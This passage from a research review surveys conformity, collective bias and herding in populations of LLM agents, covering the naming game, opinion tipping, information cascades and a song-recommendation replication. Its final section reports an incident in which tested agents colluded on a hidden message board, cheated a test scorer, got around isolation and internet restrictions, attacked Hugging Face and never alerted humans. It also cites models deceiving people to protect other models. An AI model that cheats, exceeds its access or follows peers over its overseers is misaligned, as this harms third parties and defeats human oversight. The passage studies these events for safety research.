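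Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had larger critical sizes. The researchers compare this with primates, whose typical group size grows with the relative size of the neocortex, and with Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose, because an agent that reads a list has no relationships to maintain. The figure for GPT-4 Turbo is also uncertain, because the researchers timed only one run with 1,000 agents.

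All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may not have the same limit. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured β in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini for groups of 20 to 500 agents. They found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew. Their agents chose between options with a political meaning instead of letters, so the results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Neither study includes a frontier model from 2026.

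### The naming game

An agent in a real system will seldom see a complete list of what all the others think. In the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how conventions form, each agent learns only from its own encounters. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had language models play it as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the population.
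2. Each agent chooses a name from the same short list, without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both choices and the score. It holds the last five encounters, and the oldest then drops out.

The researchers prompt the model to predict what a player will do next and treat the prediction as that player's move. The prompt does not mention that the player belongs to a population, and no player gains anything from agreement across the whole group.

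Populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters agreed on a single letter. This took at most 15 rounds for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer for the older Llama 2 70B. At first, several letters were about equally common. Once one letter became more common than the others, agents that used it matched their partners more often and so kept using it, and it soon displaced the rest. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

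### Collective bias

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, which would not happen if the letters were interchangeable. This was partly because the agents nearly always began with "A" when the whole alphabet was available, and "A" became the convention. But some letters also became the convention more often in populations whose agents had shown no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues call this a *collective bias*, a preference that a group settles on but that its members show less, or not at all, when tested alone.

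A version with only two letters, Q and M, showed how the collective bias began. In its first encounter, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. It then almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third encounter, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. After an agent played M while its partner played Q, and then played Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the two letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, although a model with no preference between the letters would have chosen Q at the same 84.8% rate. Agents therefore drifted toward M, which made M more likely to produce a match, and the population settled on it.

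The bias appears during interaction, but it comes from a property of the single model. Testing an agent only with an empty memory does not reveal it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game with two words and a memory of five encounters, which allows 1,365 possible histories. They recorded how likely a model is to choose each word after each history, then simulated large populations by drawing choices from those probabilities. The results closely matched smaller simulations that called the model at each step. For this simple game, tests of a single agent are enough to predict the group's behavior, provided they cover the situations that will arise in the group.

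### Larger groups and stronger biases

Flint and colleagues replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "straight" and "gay", and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. In 1,000 simulations with 24 agents, they compared an agent's first choice with the word its population settled on. Some populations amplified the agents' initial preference. Others developed a preference when their agents had started out nearly neutral, or settled on the word their agents had initially disfavoured.

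In the standard mathematical naming game, agents have a fixed preference, so only amplification can occur. The other two outcomes arise because a language model's preference changes with its memory, and they also depend on the model. For the pair "her" and "his", agents of all four models made nearly the same first choices, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

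Group size often determined how strong the bias was. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African".

| Number of agents | Share of simulations that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome in a small population, but in a large one, chance events mostly cancel out and leave the systematic tendency. Similarly, a coin that lands on heads 55% of the time produces a majority of heads in 57% of three-toss series, but in more than 99.9% of 1,001-toss series.

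Population size can also reverse the outcome. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The size at which the outcome becomes fully predictable varies widely, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair never settled. Large Llama populations, for example, remained divided between "old" and "young". A test with a handful of agents can therefore miss a bias that is almost certain to appear in a larger deployment.

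These results seem to conflict with the critical group sizes found earlier, since larger groups became more predictable here but less able to agree in the earlier experiment. This is probably because a naming-game agent reads about five encounters regardless of population size, while the list of opinions in the earlier experiment grows with every additional agent.

### Overturning a convention

Agents have little reason to abandon an established convention, because an agent that tries another name will usually fail to match its partner. But a few agents that never stop using an alternative name can gradually weaken the convention. Each encounter with one of them adds a failure to another agent's memory, and models usually respond to failure by switching names.

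Ashery and colleagues let populations settle on one of two letters, then added agents that always played the other. The whole population adopted the committed agents' letter if there were enough of them, and remained mixed otherwise. In comparable experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. For language models it ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. The letter that populations tended to choose on their own was harder to replace, and Llama 3.1 70B populations abandoned the other one even without committed agents.

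*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extends this to sets of eight options. In large populations, the minority needed to change a convention settles at a fixed share, but that share can differ greatly with the direction of change. In populations run on a DeepSeek model, 3% was enough to move the convention from one emotion label to another, while the reverse took more than 63%. Someone who cannot impose a convention directly may therefore be able to do so in two steps, through a third option that is easy to reach and easy to leave. However, fewer than a tenth of the routes through one intermediate option needed less total commitment than the direct change.

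### Adding a preference to the majority force

Agents choosing between meaningless letters have little reason to resist the group. In the 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and tested nine models in groups of 50. The procedure was otherwise much the same, with each agent reading the others' opinions and choosing again. To describe the results, they added a term $h$ for the model's own preference:

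$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh\left[\beta(m + h)\right] + 1\right\}$$

A positive $h$ has the same effect as extra supporters of the first option. In a group of 50 that is evenly divided, an $h$ of 0.2 makes an agent choose as if the split were 30–20. The group then moves toward the first option and stays there.

The outcome can differ if most agents start with the option that the model is biased against. The table shows the average lean over successive rounds when β is 2 and 45 of 50 agents start with that option.

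| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| h = 0.4 | −0.80 | −0.66 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The stronger preference brings the group back, but the weaker one does not. With $h$ = 0.2, about 94% of the agents continue to support an option that the same model would reject in an evenly divided group. Physicists call such a state metastable, because it is not the one the system would normally settle in but can last for a very long time. It can exist only if β is above 1 and the preference is weaker than

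$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{arctanh}\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{\beta}}$$

This limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3, so stronger conformity can hold a group against a stronger preference.

Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When 45 of 50 agents started with the second, nearly all the groups kept it. At intermediate starting points, the outcome varied from run to run. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups of the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting point the researchers tried. The researchers' measurements indicated that a metastable state, in which a group keeps the disfavoured opinion if enough agents start with it, was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Gemma 3 27B, about 60% in Gemini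 2.5 Flash and about 30% in GPT-5 mini. They checked their formula for predicting this on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. It separated the pairs for which groups returned to the favoured opinion from those for which they did not.

### Tipping points and reversibility

Groups that start evenly divided do not enter these states unless something pushes them. De Marzo and colleagues used stubborn agents that never change their opinion, like the committed minorities in the naming game. They added 35 stubborn agents that favored biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The stubborn agents influenced the others only by appearing on the list. The ordinary agents switched and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. On energy, De Marzo and colleagues added 225 stubborn agents to a group of 50, but the group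 returned to its original position once they left.

The adoption rule predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group to the other side. Ordinary agents respond to the balance of opinion across the whole list, including the stubborn agents, and the group tips when it no longer has a stable position on its original side. For 50 agents with β = 2 and $h$ = 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents are needed. The predicted tipping points closely matched the observed ones across models. In some cases, stubborn agents reportedly tipped the group while making up less than 10% of it.

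This behaviour is called hysteresis, which means that a change remains after its cause is removed. No agent remembers the stubborn ones, but their effect persists because each agent that reads the current list of opinions adds another entry on the same side.

De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because larger models in a family tended to have a higher β. Their formula suggests that a higher β has mixed effects, making more unwanted states durable but also making a group harder to push out of the position it prefers. With $h$ still at 0.2, raising β from 2 to 3 increases the number of stubborn agents needed to move the group from about 20 to 28. Whether a group becomes safer or more vulnerable therefore depends on where it starts and how many entries an attacker can control.

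An attacker may not need any agents at all. A false list would work equally well, and so would a small number of accounts that post often enough to look like a majority. (The next section deals with running counts of what others have chosen.)

### Agreement without much influence

Copies of one model may also agree because they share a preference, even if they have little influence on one another. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, arranged agents on a square grid, told each one whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no", and asked which state it wanted. He then separated the neighbours' effect from the model's own preference. In all three small models he tested, which had 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the preference was far stronger than the effect of a neighbour.

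Llama 3.1 8B responded most to its neighbours, and only at the lowest randomness setting. Even then, the fitted values imply that an agent with four "no" neighbours would still choose "yes" about 94% of the time. De Nobili concludes that such agreement is worth no more than one agent's repeated answer.

This is consistent with the other experiments. "Yes" and "no" are the labels that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia avoided because those words carry a strong bias, and small models tend to have a weaker majority force. Llama 3.1 8B also showed no metastable state in the test on gender. But researchers can't tell from consensus alone whether agents influenced one another. They have to vary what the agents see of the others, or start groups from different positions.

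### What "misaligned" means in these studies

In AI safety, a misaligned system usually means one that acts against its developers' intentions or human values. The two studies with "collective misalignment" in their titles use the term more narrowly. Flint and colleagues apply it when a population's outcome departs from its agents' initial preference. They state that this meaning applies only within the coordination task and does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Both words in a pair earn the same points, and a population that settles on "gay" has found a word that two players can match on without expressing any view about gay people.

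In their study of opinion pairs, De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start. By this definition, a group of agents that preferred a harmful policy would count as misaligned if pressure led it to support a harmless one. The 100 pairs also include cats and dogs, pizza and pasta, and many political disputes in which human values do not favor one side. De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that aligning individual models does not guarantee collective safety.

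That conclusion is a reasonable warning because the experiment shows that a model's stated position can depend on what others appear to think. The experiment does not show that groups of safe agents take harmful actions. It also does not quite establish that the agents were "individually aligned", because the researchers inferred $h$ from answers the agents gave when shown a list of other agents' opinions, not from separate safety tests. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press item on the *Science Advances* study, also describes groups of agents that make wrong decisions in complete agreement, but neither choice was wrong in the experiment with letters.

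In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied teams of agents working toward a common business goal. On average, the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical than those of a single agent. However, this comparison does not show that conformity caused the difference.

### From binary choices to deployed agents

The basic pattern holds when the prompt changes. In the study of opinion pairs, the S-shaped curve remained when the researchers changed the wording of the introduction or the randomness of the replies. Flint and colleagues also tried a version of the naming game in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Groups still developed a bias where individual agents had none, and the bias still grew with group size, although the researchers could not confirm that biases reverse in this version.

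Deployed agents differ from these players in ways that probably reduce conformity. They keep a record of what they have said and done, which made Qwen 72B harder to sway in the earlier tests. The agents on the list could not see even their own current opinion. In the opinion experiment, the researchers also switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, and more reasoning might have reduced conformity. The prompt required one of two answers and offered no evidence except the opinions of others, so a model that followed the list did not necessarily ignore anything it knew.

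Other differences could increase or reduce the effect. In all the group experiments with β or the naming game, every agent ran on the same model, and in most of them any agent could meet or see any other. Models with different preferences might find it harder to agree, or one model might lead the others. Real agents also exchange arguments and tool results, and their choices have consequences, so they may encounter evidence that a consensus is mistaken. If the task provides no such evidence, as with a naming scheme or a shared way of dividing work, the naming game is a closer model. Flint and colleagues cite a case outside these games in which agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel and developed their own conventions within hours.

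Even for the simple task, values measured in one setting may not hold in another. De Marzo and colleagues found that changing the introduction to the list could move an opinion pair into or out of the region where a group gets stuck. A developer who wanted to use β and $h$ as a safety test would therefore have to measure them with the prompts, memory and group size of the actual system.

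## Herding on the choices of earlier agents

In many systems an agent can see what earlier agents chose but not why. It may see only a running total, such as the number of approvals each candidate has received. Economists have studied this situation in people since 1992 and have shown in theory that a group can settle on the wrong option even when every member reasons correctly.

### The theory of information cascades

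*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose one after another between two unfamiliar restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%), and each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person who arrives first has the only tip for A and goes there. The second person infers that tip from the choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she follows the known odds and goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision as she did. All 100 people end up at A, although the tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

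Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, called this process an informational cascade. A cascade begins when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private information. Suppose agents choose in turn between two options that look equally good at first. Each has a private signal, such as the result of its own search, that points to the right option 70% of the time. The signals are independent, and each agent sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

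1. The first agent follows its signal.
2. The second agent infers the first signal from the first choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two conflict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and the agent follows its own signal.
3. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. If both are A, the two signals behind them put the odds at $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$ to 1 in favour of A. A private signal for B reduces the odds only to 2.3 to 1, so the third agent should choose A whatever its signal.
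4. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have chosen A in any case. It learns nothing new and also chooses A, as does every agent after it.

The first two agents both choose correctly 49% of the time and both choose wrongly 9% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, and the process starts again with the next two. The probability that the group eventually locks onto the wrong option is therefore

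$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.7^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

This happens quickly. After ten agents, the chance that no cascade has begun is only about 1.3%.

An agent that relied on its own signal would be wrong 30% of the time, so each one has good reason to follow earlier agents. But if 100 agents followed the majority of their pooled signals, they would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. In a cascade, later agents' choices do not reveal their private signals, so adding more agents does not reduce the 15.5% error rate. Banerjee calls this loss a herd externality, because an agent that joins the crowd makes a good choice for itself but deprives later agents of information.

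The exact share of wrong cascades depends on what agents do in a tie. Banerjee has them follow their own signals, as above. Bikhchandani and colleagues have them toss a coin, which raises the share to about 24.7%, since two matching choices may then reflect one signal and a coin toss that happened to match it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, points out that slight overconfidence can therefore help a group, because an agent that trusts itself a little too much in a tie reveals its signal to the others.

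A slightly better-informed first agent, however, can make the outcome worse. If everyone knows that its signal is right 71% of the time and every other agent's is right 70% of the time, the second agent should defer to it. The whole group then depends on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. As a traditional remedy, the survey mentions the Talmud's account that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority.

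Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. If A led by two signals, one public signal for B would cut the lead to one, and the next agent with a private signal for B would again face a tie.

### How models weigh their own evidence

The theory assumes that agents combine evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that agents that pair a language model with this rule will herd after a finite number of choices. The proof does not show how models behave when they must weigh the evidence themselves.

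*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested a single step of the process in nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the medical version, the model chose between two diagnoses that were initially equally likely. It received one symptom, which pointed to the right diagnosis 66.7% of the time, and the opinions of one to three clinicians, who were each also right 66.7% of the time. Both kinds of evidence were 55% accurate in a legal version and 70% accurate in an investment version.

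The models responded sensibly to the balance of evidence. In the investment task, they chose the more likely option 85.4% of the time when its probability was 70%, and always when it was 84% or higher. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the medical and investment tasks, the models gave every source too little weight. In the legal task, where the evidence was weakest, they weighted the opinions of other people or AI systems above 1.55 and their own evidence at 0.81.

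With those weights, a single earlier choice would usually override an opposing private signal. A sequence of such agents would tend to copy the first agent's choice, even before one option led by two choices. The experiment did not test this, because the advisers' opinions were fixed in advance. It also changed the subject matter along with the reliability of the evidence, so the use of legal cases may explain part of the difference.

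*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) moved closer to financial markets by repeating classic experiments on investor herding with language models as the investors. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed market trends less than people do. However, when explicitly guided to maximise profit, they could be induced to herd in cases where, in theory, they should.

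### The Music Lab experiment, with people and with models

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment called Music Lab, in which people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided participants among nine "worlds" that developed separately. In one, participants had no information about others' choices. In the other eight, they saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. A first experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and a second listed them by number of downloads.

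Visible download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when they also determined the order of the list. A song could become a hit in one world and not in another because of a few early downloads. Songs with strong appeal still tended to recover from a poor start.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and presented only the titles and lyrics. For each model they created 17 worlds:

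| Condition | Worlds | Agents per world | What an agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order |
| Counts | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with the number of recommendations so far |
| Counts and ranking | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by number of recommendations, with the counts |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles from the list, read the lyrics of those songs and decided whether to recommend each one. Its recommendations were added to the counts before the next agent began. Popularity could therefore help a song at both stages, by making an agent more likely to read its lyrics and more likely to recommend it.

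### Divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Both start from a song's share of all the recommendations in its world. The first, Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares in a world with visible counts depart from those in the independent world:

$$D = \sum_{i} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share in the world with counts and $q_i$ is its share in the independent world. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's total because the formula doesn't work with a share of zero. The result is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

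The second measure, unpredictability, compares the eight worlds in a condition with one another. For each song, the researchers average the difference in its share across all 28 pairs of worlds, then average the results over all songs.

An example with two songs shows why both measures are needed. If each song gets half of the recommendations in the independent world, a world that splits 90% to 10% has a divergence of about 0.37. If all eight worlds favour the same song by that margin, unpredictability is zero, and the counts have distorted the outcome in a consistent direction. If four worlds favour one song and four the other, the divergence is still 0.37 but unpredictability rises to 0.46, which suggests that early chance events decided the winner.

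### What happened in the model populations

Visible counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. On average, models diverged about nine times as much as people with counts alone and about four times as much with counts and ranking. Ranking increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models, but the ratio was smaller because ranking increased divergence proportionally more among people.

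The worlds also developed very differently from one another. With counts and ranking, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds of the same model, which is more than the average song's share (2.1%). The difference between two random halves of the independent population was only about 0.3 points. Lowering the randomness of the models' replies did not make the worlds more alike.

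In most cases, the first few agents determined the result. The table shows how closely the songs' shares in worlds with visible counts matched two possible predictors: the songs' shares in the independent world, and the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. (For the second predictor, the shares cover only the agents after the first 30.)

| Population | Independent world: counts | Independent world: counts and ranking | First 30: counts | First 30: counts and ranking |
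|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.812 | 0.674 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.844 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

Thirty agents can make at most 120 recommendations among 48 songs, so their choices are only a rough guide to what a population likes. Yet these choices predicted later popularity better than those of 1,440 independent agents in 12 of 13 models with counts alone and in all 13 with ranking. Among people, this was true only with ranking.

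Choices in the human worlds also tended to correct over time. When Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half, the later half was closer to independent taste in 15 of the 16 human worlds. In the model populations, the direction of change varied from one world to the next, and with ranking the average change was close to zero. The researchers note that a correction might still occur in a longer run.

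More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between divergence and a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several performance tests, was −0.85 with ranking. With counts alone it was −0.55, just short of statistical significance. Models that reason before they answer also herded less. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts and 3.2 times as far with ranking, and their worlds were nearly twice as unpredictable.

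The reasoning models scored 32 on average and the others 11, so thirteen models are too few to separate the two explanations. The exceptions suggest that reasoning alone is not enough. GPT-5 nano reasons but has a low score, and its recommendations were further from independent taste than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored higher and answered without reasoning. Populations with lower divergence did not always correct themselves.

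Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence with ranking from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell in every model. Part of the effect therefore comes from limited attention, because agents can't recommend a song on its merits if they never open it.

The agents did not necessarily make mistakes, since no song is objectively the right one and an agent that has to recommend songs to others can reasonably consider earlier recommendations. The problem, as in the theory, is that hundreds of later recommendations may add little information to the first 30.

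### Why the human comparison is only qualitative

The figures of nine and four times the human divergence come from comparing two experiments that differed in much more than their participants. In the human experiment, people listened to songs by real bands, sampled as many as they wished, and downloaded songs for themselves. The models read the lyrics of generated songs, had to read exactly four, and recommended songs to others. The layout also differed, since people who saw counts without ranking chose from a grid and models chose from a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a rough benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is still needed.

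These differences could affect the comparison in either direction. People strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most models did not. Some of the apparent human response to popularity in the ranked worlds was therefore probably a response to position, so the comparison may understate the difference between models and people.

The choice of measure may exaggerate the herding. Models' recommendations were already concentrated on fewer songs in the independent world, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality, where 0 means equal shares) of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. When a song starts with almost no share, its share can grow many times over, and divergence is very sensitive to such jumps. Measured by the Gini coefficient, reasoning models reacted less than people did. Their inequality rose by 0.13 with counts and 0.19 with ranking,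 compared with 0.15 and 0.31 for people.

The comparisons between models are more reliable, because all 13 had the same songs and instructions.

### Feeds ranked by the agents' own votes

On a social platform, agents see each other's posts as well as a count of likes. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) studies the effect of such a feed on a small simulated platform. Twelve agents with different personas and evenly balanced opinions discussed a platform policy question, such as whether to label AI-generated content. In each of six rounds, every agent wrote a short post, stated its position on a scale from −3 to 3 and voted on other agents' posts. From the second round on, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. A control group saw only the topic. Usman and Williamson used seven open-weight models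 with 3 to 14 billion parameters and fixed their analysis plan before the 448 main trials.

The feed made the agents' final posts more similar in wording. The increase was small, about 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, but it appeared in six of the seven models and on all four topics. Opinions did not clearly converge. In the four smaller models, a minority opinion was 3.9 percentage points less likely to survive, mostly because of one Qwen model, and the three larger models showed no reliable change. The control group saw no posts, so the study cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of reading other agents' posts.

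Usman and Williamson also tested whether a message is more persuasive when it comes from several accounts. They compared a single hostile account that argued for one side in every round with four accounts that made the same argument in their own words. Both campaigns reached each agent exactly five times. Using four accounts moved opinions 0.06 points more in the smaller models and 0.04 points less in the larger ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

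This is consistent with the finding that four wrong peers sway a model more than one, because each agent on the platform saw only one hostile post at a time, next to four ordinary ones, and never saw several accounts oppose it at once. The result suggests that the number of accounts matters little when the amount of exposure is the same. In practice, an attacker with more accounts can usually post more often and reach more agents, and could also use the extra votes to push a post up the ranking. The experiment deliberately excluded these advantages.

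### Capable models and arbitrary choices

More capable models were less influenced by the song counts, but they tended to follow the majority more in the experiments with meaningless letters. The likely reason is that the letters gave a model nothing to go on except the other agents' choices, and more capable models picked up that pattern more consistently. With songs, an agent could also compare the lyrics with its persona's taste.

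The formula for the majority force, β, allows for both results once it includes the model's own preference, $h$. Suppose that 70% of a group supports option B. A model with no preference chooses B 77% of the time if β is 1.5 and 92% of the time if β is 3, so the model with the higher β conforms more. Now suppose both models are given a reason to prefer A, which has little effect on the lower-β model ($h$ = 0.1) but its full effect on the higher-β model ($h$ = 0.6). The lower-β model still chooses B 71% of the time, but the higher-β model does so only 23% of the time. These values are illustrative, because the song experiment did not measure β or $h$.

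Other results fit this explanation. Models gave too much weight to other opinions when their own evidence was only 55% reliable, and they relied mainly on private information in the investment experiments. Among the open-weight models tested on factual questions, the more accurate ones conformed less. But no experiment has tested the same models on both the letters and the songs. The two studies also used different generations of models, and several of the capable models in the song experiment reasoned before answering, which may have helped them resist the counts.

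How strongly a model follows others can also vary within one task. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing what their contacts did. How far a post spread depended on both its content and the network. An agent's decision depended on the number of contacts it had as well as the proportion who had shared the post. After measuring the agents' responses under those conditions, the researchers could predict whether a post would spread through a network and how many initial sharers it needed, without querying the model again.

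## Rule-breaking that follows other agents' example

In the experiments so far, peers affected which answer, word or song a model chose. An agent at work also has rules to follow, and it may see other agents break them. The evidence on whether this leads it to break them too is recent and comes mainly from one large incident in 2026 and two experiments that followed it.

### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

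In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared system for installing software.

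METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened on this message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two employees to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

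Fifty-three agents were posting within three hours of the first message, and roughly 1,200 had taken part by July 13. In most posts, they shared ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. Some agents assigned work to others, and in a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until one of them reported a first success on July 11, and then participation quickly passed 90%. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack fell outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

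Peers could also discourage rule-breaking. One agent considered emailing a real person to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped it. A third agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. But METR found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead, leaving the group that was breaking the rules to decide what was acceptable.

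Agents also used the board to persuade others to give up their own chance of passing the test. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to end its run early or disable the program it was supposed to attack. One agent with most of its budget left hesitated because this would forfeit its chance, but agreed after others told it to go ahead. It believed that the scorer would already disqualify it for cheating, so it had less to lose. Another agent declined a similar experiment after weighing the risk to its own result. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that models have also deceived people and sabotaged their work to stop other models from being shut down.

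### What the logs can show about cause

The agent that wrote "peers doing it" gave two reasons for continuing, and its transcript cannot show whether either alone would have been enough. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same task without the board, or a solvable task with the board. The transcripts don't include this comparison because METR examined only agents that had used the board.

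Those agents were not typical of the test as a whole. OpenAI's own report on the incident found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents on the board therefore already had a strong reason to cheat, and many might have broken rules without encouragement.

The sudden rise in participation is also hard to interpret. It followed the news that one agent had succeeded, from which the others could infer that a promising approach was now available. An agent with no tendency to follow its peers could have joined for that reason alone.

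METR had AI agents label the reasons that 100 participants gave in the hour when most agents joined. Each participant could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five had received an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. No category covered the reasoning that an act is acceptable because others are doing it, so these figures do not show how common that reasoning was.

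The labels are also uncertain. METR did not have time to check them carefully, and they were produced by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and does not rule out that the model was deliberately misleading.

OpenAI is more confident about the cause. It attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages to peer models that "caused those models to deviate from their goal". However, its review of earlier training suggests that the agents had learned much of this behaviour before July. Training had rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. It had also reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, probably because OpenAI trained its models to work together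 through an official channel. On May 8, before the first message board existed, an agent with a blocked task tried on its own to get around its internet restriction.

Researchers can conclude even less when they have only the messages. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public wikis by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions during a web research task. The people who found the posts note that the agents' private reasoning would be much better evidence of their motives.

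### Ten teammates and a forbidden folder

Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a controlled experiment that Check Point, a cybersecurity company, published in October 2026. One live agent worked on a finance team with ten scripted teammates. To finish a report, it needed a file from a folder that its instructions prohibited it from accessing. It could follow its instructions only by saying that it was blocked and asking for help.

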